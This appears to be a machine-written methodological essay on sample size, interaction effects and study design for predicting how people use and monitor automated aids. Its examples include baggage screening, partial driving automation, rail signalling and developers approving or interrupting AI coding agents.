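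Some researchers still defend the original argument. *Individual Responses versus Aggregate Group-Level Results* (2023) discusses how psychologists who study growth mindset, the belief that people can develop their abilities, have called for a "heterogeneity revolution." They suggest that many findings fail to replicate because researchers ignore differences in how people respond. The article notes that claims about growth mindset have shifted from large gains for students overall to gains for particular groups and circumstances. Drzakowski similarly explained her null results by moderators. This is reasonable if the researcher then names the moderator and tests it on new data, but otherwise no result could count against the theory.

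Cronbach's regress is also less of a problem for prediction than for finding general laws. Someone forecasting the use of a detector can ignore any interaction too small to improve the forecast, however many there are.

### How many people

To find the number of people needed to detect a correlation, one converts it to Fisher's z, as for the intervals around the 2005 correlations:

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / z]² + 3.

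The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance threshold, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, which is the chance of a significant result if the correlation is real. For r = .19, the average correlation Brady and colleagues found between conscientiousness and performance on monitoring tasks, z is 0.192 and n is about 215.

The next table applies the formula to other correlations. Its last column gives the power of a study with 129 people, the number who could choose whether to use the detector in 2005.

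| True correlation | Share of variance explained | People needed for 80% power | Power with 129 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| .25 | 6.3% | 123 | 82% |
| .20 | 4.0% | 194 | 62% |
| .19 | 3.6% | 215 | 58% |
| .10 | 1.0% | 783 | 20% |
| .045 | 0.2% | about 3,900 | 8% |

*Interaction analyses* (Baranger, 2019) gives the same sample size, 123 people, for detecting a correlation of .25. For detecting an interaction equivalent to a correlation of .087, the standard calculation gives about 1,034 people.

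Interactions of the size in the last row are typical in published research. *Effect Size and Power in Assessing Moderating Effects of Categorical Variables* (Aguinis, Beaty and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 30 years of articles in three leading journals of applied psychology and management. It covered 261 interactions between a continuous predictor, such as a test score, and a grouping such as gender. The size of each was measured by f², the variance an interaction explains divided by the variance left unexplained. The median f² was .002, a tenth of the .02 that psychologists conventionally call small, even though the researchers who tested these interactions had predicted nearly all of them.

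Aguinis and colleagues also calculated that two groups of 158 people, the median group size, have 80 percent power when f² is .0253. This matches the formula. An f² of .0253 is equivalent to a correlation of √(.0253 / 1.0253), or .157, for which the formula gives 316 people, the same total. For an f² of .002, the equation they used gives about 3,930 people, close to the 3,900 in the table. The studies they reviewed had a median power of 17 percent for an effect that small.

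The true size of these interactions is unclear. Aguinis and colleagues think that poor measurement and design made many of them look smaller than they were. But f² cannot be negative, so chance alone makes it look larger than zero. In a study with two groups of 158 people each and no interaction, the median f² would be about .0015, not much below .002. Most of the moderators were characteristics of people or organisations, and a task change imposed by an experimenter may have a much larger effect.

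A study can need fewer people if it also measures the variables that have large main effects. Suppose an interaction explains 0.2 percent of all the variance in use, and the main effects of the detector, the task and the person explain 30 percent. Measuring those main effects leaves less variance unexplained, so about 2,700 people would be enough to detect the interaction. *Adult attachment, loneliness, and self-reported sleep outcomes* (2026) gives 2,500 as the minimum sample for an interaction equivalent to a correlation of .05, while the formula gives about 3,140. That study's calculation also allowed for substantial main effects, which probably explains the difference.

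### The shape of the interaction

The size of an interaction depends heavily on its shape. The next table shows how many people a researcher would need to compare the effect of conscientiousness in a short session with its effect in a long one, with different people in each.

| Correlation in the short session | Correlation in the long session | People needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| No short session | .19 | 215 |
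| −.19 | .19 | 218 |
| 0 | .19 | 855 |
| .10 | .19 | 3,715 |

If the trait matters only in the long session, detecting the difference between sessions takes four times as many people as detecting the trait's effect in a study with only the long session. Dividing people between two sessions halves the number in each, and the difference between two uncertain estimates is more uncertain than either estimate. If the trait has equally large but opposite effects in the two sessions, the difference is twice as large, so detecting it takes no more people than the study with only the long session. Drzakowski's explanation for conscientiousness, that 20 minutes was too short for it to matter, fits the pattern in the third row.

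*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* (2023) sorts interactions into 12 shapes and recommends sample sizes for them. According to the summary by Schweizer and Köppel (2025) in *In Search of the Lost Interaction*, 80 percent power requires 256 people for a typical interaction in which an effect reverses, 1,024 for one in which it disappears, and 5,575 for one in which it only gets weaker. These numbers assume that a typical reversal is as large as a median main effect in psychology, so a researcher with good reason to expect a larger interaction would need fewer people.

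Schweizer and Köppel also describe an analysis of 131 attempts to repeat published findings. Only 8 of 41 interactions replicated, compared with 48 of the 90 other effects. Low power is a likely reason, but researchers may also have looked for interactions after failing to find a main effect.

### Measurement error and uneven groups

Measurement error affects an interaction more than a main effect because an interaction involves at least two measures. To test whether trust and self-efficacy interact, a researcher centres both scores (subtracts the average from each) and multiplies them. If the two are uncorrelated, the reliability of the product is the product of their reliabilities. Questionnaires with reliabilities of .88 and .82, both respectable, give

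.88 × .82 ≈ .72.

If the product has a reliability of .72, a true correlation of .10 between it and the outcome would appear as .10 × √.72, or about .085. Detecting it would take about 1,085 people instead of 783. The product of four measures that each have a reliability of .80 has a reliability of only .41.

Setting a factor experimentally avoids much of this loss, because the researcher knows exactly who had the better detector and who had two jobs. The product of conscientiousness and number of jobs is then about as reliable as the conscientiousness score alone. This is a good reason to vary machine, task and situation instead of asking people to rate them.

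Even with better measurement, some interactions would still be hard to find. Aguinis and colleagues estimated that perfectly reliable measures of the predictor and the outcome would have raised the median f² they found only from .002 to .003.

Power also depends on the mix of people in the study. Aguinis and Stone-Romero (1997), in *Methodological Artifacts in Moderated Multiple Regression and Their Effects on Statistical Power*, found in simulations that uneven groups and a restricted range of scores could greatly reduce power. For example, comparing 270 novices with 30 experienced screeners is only as precise as comparing 54 of each. Sampling only students who are fairly conscientious also reduces power. If the standard deviation of their conscientiousness scores is 70 percent of that among working screeners, the study needs about twice as many people.

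### Interactions that depend on the scale

Some interactions appear or disappear depending on how a researcher expresses the outcome. The invented figures below show the share of bags on which people use a detector.

| | Easy images | Hard images |
|---|---|---|
| Less trusting people | 10% | 20% |
| More trusting people | 20% | 36% |
| Difference in percentage points | 10 | 16 |
| Ratio of the percentages | 2.0 | 1.8 |
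| Ratio of the odds | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Trust affects use of the detector more on hard images when the effect is measured in percentage points, but more on easy images when it is measured as a ratio of percentages. When it is measured in odds (the chance of using the detector divided by the chance of not using it), trust has the same effect on both, so there is no interaction on that scale.

Domingue (2022) warned that researchers can find false interactions when the statistical model doesn't suit the way the outcome was measured. The risk is especially high when the outcome is use of an optional aid, because people may rarely switch it on, as in Drzakowski's experiment. Scores bunched near zero leave little room for any factor to lower them, so an ordinary regression can show an interaction that isn't real.

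Changing the scale can remove some interactions but not all. *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (2017) distinguishes qualitative interactions, in which a treatment helps one group and harms another, from quantitative ones, in which it affects both groups in the same direction but by different amounts. Converting between percentages, odds and logarithms never changes which of two values is larger, so an effect that reverses on one scale reverses on all three. A researcher who predicts a quantitative interaction should therefore choose the scale before seeing the data. Odds are a sensible choice for decisions about whether to use an aid. The researcher should also report percentage points, because the number of unchecked errors depends on them.

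### Covariates and moderators

Researchers often include personality in a study without testing whether it changes the effect of anything else. They enter the trait as a covariate, meaning that they estimate its effect and assume it is the same in every condition:

reliance = b₀ + b₁ × trait + b₂ × capability.

To test the trait as a moderator, they have to add a product:

reliance = b₀ + b₁ × trait + b₂ × capability + b₃ × trait × capability.

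Suppose that people who are one standard deviation more trusting of machines hand over 12 percentage points more of their work than others do to a very capable system, but the same share to a poor one. If half the data come from each system, the first equation gives an estimated effect of 6 points for both, so detecting the difference requires the second equation.

*Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned study in which about 100 Americans will sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt with an automated helper called Otto. They can give Otto any share of the work, from none to all, and change it at any time. Each person will play three rounds in random order, one in which Otto can sort 20 percent of the pieces in time, one with 50 percent and one with 80 percent. Before the task, the researchers will measure cultural norms, general trust in people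 and machines, and expectations of Otto, which the paper describes as covariates.

The planned equation predicts trust from seven measures separately at each of three levels of capability, without a product term. This lets a trait have a different effect at each level, but it doesn't test whether the effects differ. The two outcomes, trust and reliance, give 42 coefficients in total, and about two of these would be significant at the 5% level even if none of the measures mattered.

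Because everyone meets all three versions of Otto, Goroza and colleagues could test for the interaction directly. They could subtract the share of work each person hands over at 20 percent capability from the share at 80 percent, and correlate the difference with the trait. With 100 people, this test would have 80 percent power to detect a correlation of about .28. They call their study exploratory, and could add the test without collecting more data.

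### A workable design

A study of baggage screening could cover all four kinds of influence with the following variables.

| Kind | Variable | How the researcher sets or measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Accuracy of the detector | Right on 85% or 65% of bags |
| Task | Number of jobs | Screening alone, or screening and answering radio calls |
| Situation | Queue | A visible line of passengers or none, with the same instructions and scoring |
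| Person | Conscientiousness, attentional control, accuracy without the detector | Full-length questionnaires and a screening test on an earlier day |

Every screener works under all eight combinations of machine, task and situation, in random order. With 40 bags per combination and ten seconds per bag, this takes about 53 minutes. In this first session, screeners can choose whether to use the detector. In a second session, it is always on, and screeners have to press a button to see the image behind its verdict, so the computer can log each check. The same people therefore decide both whether to use the detector and whether to check it, unlike in the 2005 study. The two detectors should have different names and colours, because Biswas and colleagues found that people carry beliefs about an AI from one task to the next.

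Varying conditions within each person also makes the interactions easier to test. *A tutorial on using the paired t test for power calculations* (2023) explains how to express an interaction between two-level factors as a single difference score for each person. For the task factor, the score is a person's use of the detector with two jobs minus their use with one. If this score correlates with conscientiousness, person and task interact.

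The same method works for the four-way interaction. For each person, the researcher calculates the task difference with the better detector and subtracts the task difference with the poorer one. The researcher does this with and without a queue, then subtracts one result from the other. If the final number correlates with conscientiousness, then machine, person, task and situation all interact.

But each subtraction adds noise. The next table assumes that people use the detector on about half the bags, that their true difference scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that these true scores correlate .30 with the trait.

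| | Person × task | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the difference score, 40 bags per condition | .76 | .17 |
| Correlation the researcher would observe | .26 | .12 |
| People needed for 80% power | 112 | 521 |

More observations per person can partly replace more people, until participants tire. With 160 bags per condition, detecting the four-way interaction would take only 194 people, but each would have to screen bags for more than three and a half hours.

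### Registering a few predictions

The researcher should publish a short list of predicted interactions before collecting data. Three such predictions follow from earlier evidence or models: conscientiousness will affect checking more in the last 20 minutes than in the first 20, attentional control will matter more with two jobs than with one, and the effect of trust on use will be smaller, relative to that of self-efficacy, when there is a queue.

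Schweizer and Köppel use a formula that shows why the list should be short. The probability that a significant interaction is real is

(power × R) / (power × R + α),

where α is the significance level and R is the ratio of real to unreal interactions among those tested. (They call R a probability, but the formula requires odds.) If 10 of the 243 possible interactions were real and the study had 20 percent power for each, it would find about two real ones and twelve false ones. Only 15 percent of its significant results would be correct. If instead the researcher tested a few interactions that were each as likely as not to exist, with 80 percent power, 94 percent would be correct.

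Dividing the 5 percent significance level by three keeps the overall risk of a false positive across three tests at 5 percent or less. Detecting an observed correlation of .19 would then take about 286 people instead of 215.

Registered predictions about who will respond to a treatment often fail. In *Not just words!*, researchers sent some students encouraging messages and predicted which students would benefit most. As predicted, the messages reduced test anxiety in students with average or low self-confidence but not in those with high self-confidence. Most of the other predictions were not supported. If the predictions had not been registered, readers might have learned only about the successes.

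### Fitting the model

A multilevel model suits this design because it separates differences between people from differences between one person's choices. For the interaction between conscientiousness (C) and number of jobs (J), it could take this form:

log odds of using the detector = b₀ + u₀ + (b₁ + u₁) × J + b₂ × C + b₃ × C × J + the effects of detector and queue.

Here u₀ is how much more or less than average a particular person uses the detector, u₁ is how much that person's response to the extra job differs from the average, and b₃ is the interaction. Leaving out u₁ would make the model treat one person's 320 choices as 320 independent pieces of evidence about conscientiousness. A study of 50 people would then appear to have 16,000 independent observations, and the risk of a false positive could rise far above 5 percent.

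No simple formula gives a linear mixed model's power to detect an interaction. Pankratz teaches researchers to estimate it by simulation in *Power analysis with mixedpower for linear mixed models (workshop materials)*. They generate data with an interaction of the size they expect, fit the model, and repeat this many times. The estimated power is the share of runs in which the interaction is significant.

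The estimated spread of u₁ shows how much people differ in their response to the extra job, whether or not any measured trait explains the differences. If the spread is close to zero, no trait can predict much about who responds differently. But a non-significant test is not enough to conclude that the spread is close to zero. *Comparing type 1 and type 2 error rates of different tests* (Nestler and Salditt, 2024) reports simulations in which tests of whether a treatment's effect varies between people had low power in small and moderate samples. Those tests were for experiments in which each person receives one treatment. Measuring each person under both conditions provides more information.

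### Comparing forecasts

To test the strong form of Drzakowski's claim, the researcher needs to compare the forecasts of at least two models, one with only main effects and one that adds the registered interactions, because an interaction can be significant without being needed for accurate prediction. A third model could add the four-way interaction, to test the strict reading of her claim separately from the looser one.

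The researcher fits the models to data from four-fifths of the people, forecasts the choices of the rest, and repeats this until everyone has been in the test group once. A common score, where lower is better, is the average of (forecast − outcome)², with the outcome being 1 if the person used the aid and 0 if not.

Even a large interaction may improve this score only slightly. In the invented example of conscientiousness and checking, a model without the interaction was wrong by 10 percentage points in every group. Its average score would be .245, while a perfect forecast of each group's rate would score .235. Most of the remaining error comes from predicting single choices, because the same person may choose differently from one bag to the next. The researcher should therefore also compare forecasts of each person's overall rate in each condition, where including the interaction would reduce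 the error much more.

The interaction model should also be compared with a main-effects model in log odds, which already allows a trait to have different effects in percentage points, as in the example with easy and hard images. If the interaction model outperforms only a main-effects model in percentage points, the choice of scale may explain the difference.

Forecasting behaviour on new tasks is a harder test. If a study has only two tasks, holding one out leaves a single task, which can't show how differences between tasks affect behaviour. With six versions of a task that differ in number of jobs, difficulty and how serious a miss is, the researcher can fit the models to five and forecast the sixth, then repeat this for each version. This gives only six forecasts for new tasks, however many people take part. The test also requires researchers to describe situations as systematically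 as they describe people, as Cronbach wanted psychologists to do, because a model can forecast behaviour on an unfamiliar task only from measured properties that the task shares with the others.

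## Checking the prediction in real use

In an experiment, the researcher decides who gets the better aid and who has two tasks. Outside the laboratory, people choose many of these conditions themselves, so machine, person, task and situation tend to vary together.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, for example, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 software developers who use AI coding agents, programs that write code and run commands on a developer's computer. Of those surveyed, 73 percent said they matched the AI model to the difficulty of the task. If everyone did this strictly, nobody would give a weak model a hard task. No amount of data would then show how people treat that combination, so a researcher could not estimate the interaction between machine and task.

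People also learn over months, and those who dislike an aid stop using it, so experienced users are partly self-selected. Employers set rules about when to use an aid, and these rules may depend on both the task and the worker.

Adjusting for these connections can change a result considerably. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent took about 12 actions per prompt for experts and 5 for novices, a difference of 140 percent. After adjustment for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with 9 percent more actions. That amounts to about 41 percent more actions per prompt for experts than for novices.

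The true effect of expertise could be closer to either figure. The unadjusted figure includes the effects of the tasks and models that experts choose, while the adjusted figure leaves out any effect that expertise has through those choices. Claude rated each user's expertise from the transcript of the same session, so the rating may partly reflect how the session went.

### Handing over control of a car

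In *The Effects of Type of Road and Driver Personality*, Halama, Thüring and Brandenburg (2023) had 38 people drive a Tesla in real traffic for about an hour, on a 24-kilometre loop in the north of Berlin. The car could control only its speed, or both its speed and steering, while the driver stayed attentive and ready to take over. None of the drivers had used such a car before, and they could turn on the automation whenever it was available. Experimenters recorded what the drivers did in six stretches of about two minutes, three on motorways and three on rural roads.

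| Automation used in the stretch | Motorway | Rural road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 (5%) | 15 (13%) |
| Speed only | 21 (18%) | 27 (24%) |
| Speed and steering | 87 (76%) | 72 (63%) |

Drivers handed over full control more often on motorways. The counts are a better guide to this difference than the published significance tests, because two of the test values are larger than is possible with these counts.

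After each stretch, drivers answered five questions aloud on a seven-point scale. Those who found the automation useful had used it more (r = .43), as had those who trusted it (.25) or thought the car's offer appropriate (.24). Those who thought the offer critical (risky) had used it less (−.21), and mental strain was unrelated to use. Drivers gave these ratings after deciding whether to hand over control, so the ratings may partly reflect that decision.

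Drivers higher in neuroticism used the automation less (r = −.40, 95 percent interval roughly −.64 to −.09). Drivers with more affinity for technology, meaning they enjoy dealing with it, used the automation more (r = .46, interval .16 to .68). As in Drzakowski's experiment, neither conscientiousness (r = −.17) nor extraversion (r = −.06) was clearly related to use.

The result for affinity is statistically stronger. Halama and colleagues tested six traits, so a strict correction would require a p-value below about .008. Affinity meets that threshold (p = .002), but neuroticism does not (p = .010). However, drivers filled in the questionnaires after the drive, so an enjoyable hour in the car may have raised their affinity scores. The personality questionnaire also had only two questions per trait.

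The study has some information on all four influences, but it deliberately varied only the type of road. Road type is a task factor, but it also affects how well the machine works, since automated steering is harder on rural roads with faint lane markings. Every driver used the same car, with two experimenters in it throughout, so the study could not test how the other factors would interact with a different machine or situation.

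Halama and colleagues tested whether the effect of road type changed during the drive, and found small changes for ratings of trust, usefulness and appropriateness. They also correlated ratings with use separately for each kind of road. Drivers' sense of risk was related to use on motorways (−.32) but not clearly on rural roads (−.14). The researchers did not test the difference between these correlations. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in six, even if all the stretches of road were independent. They were not, because each driver contributed three stretches on each kind of road.

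They did not test whether neuroticism or affinity mattered more on one kind of road than on another, the comparison most relevant to Drzakowski's claim. They could have tested this with a difference score for each driver, but with 38 drivers the test would have had 80 percent power only for correlations of about .44 or larger.

### Rail signallers and reliability

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied 21 signallers who had worked with the same automated system for at least five years. The system sets routes for trains on parts of the British railway and decides which late train goes first. It does not indicate which route it will set next, so signallers rely on experience to judge when to step in. They can switch it off, but only one of the 21 chose not to use it.

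A researcher watched each signaller for 90 minutes and noted every five seconds what he was doing. On average, signallers spent 48 percent of the time only monitoring and 9 percent intervening. Monitoring ranged from 16 to 73 percent of the time, and intervening from 1 to 19 percent.

Balfe and colleagues separated the effect of the person from that of the task by comparing each signaller with others at the same workstation at the same time of day, when the train traffic was nearly identical. They sorted 19 signallers into groups with low, medium and high levels of each activity, then compared the low and high groups' answers to 19 statements about the system. Signallers who intervened least were more likely to agree that they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions. The two groups differed on only one of six statements about reliability and competence.

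Balfe and colleagues concluded that understanding may matter more than reliability in real safety-critical work, but their evidence for this ranking is weak. They compared only eight signallers who intervened little with five who intervened often. The two groups' answers differed by about 1.6 standard deviations on the clearest statement about understanding and 1.4 on the one about reliability. With 13 people, those figures are too close to rank. The researchers also made dozens of comparisons and do not mention correcting for this.

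The result also does not contradict laboratory findings that reliability affects use. Laboratory studies usually compare people whose aids differ in reliability. The signallers all used the same system, so its actual reliability could not explain why some intervened more than others. They also all agreed that it performs well when trains run normally, so that opinion could not explain the difference either. Reliability may still explain why nearly all of them left the system on.

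The study adds a person factor, understanding of the automation, that short experiments are likely to miss. Someone who uses an unfamiliar aid for 20 minutes has little chance to learn why it makes its decisions, while signallers have years. The causal direction is uncertain. Understanding might make people step in less, or people might step in often because they see more decisions that puzzle them. A signaller who overrules a poor decision may prevent a delay, so an intervention is not necessarily disuse, although Balfe and colleagues call it that.

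None of the 19 statements separated signallers who monitored a lot from those who monitored little. This fits the idea that use and monitoring have different causes, but the measure of monitoring was also rough. The observer recorded monitoring only when a signaller was doing nothing else, and judged how actively the signaller was watching from the signaller's posture.

Three signallers happened to be observed twice. One behaved almost identically both times, and another behaved differently on a day with disruption. The third behaved very differently on two days at the same workstation, although both days ran smoothly. Balfe and colleagues attribute the differences in monitoring to the individual, but a single 90-minute observation cannot distinguish a lasting habit from one day's behaviour. Forecasting habits would require several days of data from each person.

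### Drivers' attention over a month

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, and MIT's AgeLab followed drivers for a month in studies published in 2024. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, drivers were much more likely to check their phones or eat while using Volvo's Pilot Assist than while driving unassisted.

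*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* describes groups of 10, 10 and 9 people. In two groups, distraction and hands-free driving with Pilot Assist were more common in the second half of the month than in the first, while in the third group both were common from the start. An hour-long experiment would have missed the increase, but these samples are too small to show which kinds of people change.

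Drivers also choose when to switch such a system on. If they do so mostly on easy roads, where they might look at a phone anyway, part of the difference in attention comes from the road. Separating the road's effect from the system's requires comparing similar stretches driven with and without the system.

The results for Tesla's Autopilot show that people can learn to satisfy a measure of attention without becoming more attentive. The car reminds drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and escalates the warning if they don't. Quartz reports that first reminders rose by 26 percent between the first and fourth weeks, while escalations fell by 64 percent. IIHS found that many drivers had learned the timing of the reminders, so fewer escalations did not necessarily mean that drivers were more attentive.

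Results may differ in newer cars. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) notes that earlier studies mostly used the first versions of these systems, sometimes with drivers new to the car. Manufacturers have since improved both the systems and their driver monitoring.

Drivers still get distracted when using hands-free systems. MIT AgeLab's *April Updates on AgeLab Driving Research* (2026) describes a federal safety board's meeting on two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. One driver had been using the infotainment system, and the other case involved phone use and alcohol. Crash investigations cannot show how common such behaviour is because they leave out drives that ended safely.

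One machine factor is how a partial automation system responds when the driver steers slightly within the lane. Some systems stay on, while others stop steering. Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation* reports a survey of 1,260 owners in which those whose systems stayed on were 40 to 48 percent less likely to take their hands off the wheel.

Permission to drive hands-free does not obviously explain the difference. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on during some manual steering, while General Motors' and Tesla's do not, and each pair includes one system that allows hands-free driving. But the owners chose their cars and reported their own behaviour. People who like to keep their hands on the wheel may prefer certain brands, which would make a difference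 between drivers look like an effect of the system.

### Approving and interrupting AI agents

Wu and colleagues also asked developers how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 activities, such as planning and testing. They divided the variation in the answers into three parts.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between developers | 27.6% |
| Differences between activities | 2.1% |
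| Everything else | 70.3% |

Developers differed from each other much more than activities did, whereas the task strongly affected what the Army aviators handed over. But the differences between developers are not all due to personality, because developers also use different agents and have different employers, and some people give higher ratings than others on any scale.

The remaining 70.3 percent includes error and could also include a large interaction between person and task. For example, one developer might give an agent freedom in testing and another in planning. Each developer rated each activity only once, so the survey cannot separate this interaction from error. Asking the same questions again a few weeks later would help, because real preferences should reappear, unlike random errors.

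The survey also found that 61 percent of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved some type of action, such as running a command, without close review. Among the other developers, the figure was 67 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain. Predicting who reviews code carefully may therefore be of little help in predicting who checks commands. These figures come from developers' own reports, not records of what they did.

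Anthropic published a study of AI agents in actual use in February 2026. According to The Decoder, new users of Claude Code let the agent act without approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users gave it more autonomy. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, reports that new users interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns and experienced users in about 9 percent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt more during complex tasks.

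Experienced users may be replacing approval of every step with general supervision. One of the two changes may also cause the other, because a user who no longer receives approval requests can stop an action only by interrupting. Manual approval was the default setting, so some new users may not have changed it yet. People who dislike the agent may also stop using it, so the figures cannot show how much any one person changed unless the analysis follows the same people over time.

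In independent data, how often users interrupted or objected varied less with the way they worked. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users of Claude Code interrupted it in 4.5 percent of turns and objected to its work in about 46 percent. These rates were similar whether the agent wrote none, some or nearly all of the code. However, the share of code an agent writes depends partly on how much the user trusts it, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the task. The developers were also early adopters willing to work in public.

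Counts of interruptions, like counts of disagreement, miss the times when people check the system and find nothing wrong. People also interrupt for reasons other than errors. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes users who had not fully explained what they wanted and stepped in to do so when they saw the agent doing something else.

Approval rates have a similar weakness, because a high rate can come from either careful checking or reflex. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of requests for permission but reject 39 percent of the agent's plans. The company suggests that many people approve requests by reflex, but a user who checks every command perfectly would also approve 97 percent if that share of the commands were harmless.

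A controlled test in the same article provides better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests.

The decline may reflect habit or fatigue, but testers who reached 50 requests may also have been those who approved quickly from the start. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would have harmed them little. Anthropic was using the results to support an automatic check that replaces most requests. It did not report any traits of the testers, so it is still unknown whether conscientious people keep checking for longer.

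The automatic check became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. A model trained earlier to predict who would switch off manual approval would now be wrong about many users, because they no longer have to switch it off.

### A checklist for a claimed prediction

The following questions apply to any claim that a model or questionnaire predicts how people will treat an automated aid.

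| Question | What the report should state | Example of what can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which decision does it predict? | Use or monitoring, and exactly what the researchers counted | Warnings escalate less often because drivers have learned their timing |
| Which population does it cover? | How people joined the study, and how experienced they were | People who volunteer to drive a Tesla may already be keen to use its automation |
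| What range of machines, tasks and situations? | Which conditions varied, and which always occurred together | A study of one car cannot show how a trait's effect changes with the machine |
| On whom did the researchers test it? | Results for people whose data did not shape the model | A correlation found in 38 drivers may be much smaller in the next 38 |
| What baseline does it beat? | The accuracy of predicting the commonest choice, of repeating each person's last choice, and of a model without interactions | "Will approve" is correct for 97 percent of permission requests |

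A result that looks impressive can fail on the last question, as Chung and Yang's decision tree did. The drivers in Berlin used some automation in 207 of 228 stretches, so a personality test that predicted this with 90 percent accuracy would do slightly worse than always answering "yes".

A model can also have high accuracy and still miss the people it is meant to find. If a model had predicted that all of Anthropic's testers would approve the dangerous command, it would have been right for 86 percent of them but would have identified none of the 143 who rejected it. When one outcome is rare, the report should state how many of those cases the model identified and how many false alarms it raised, as well as its accuracy.
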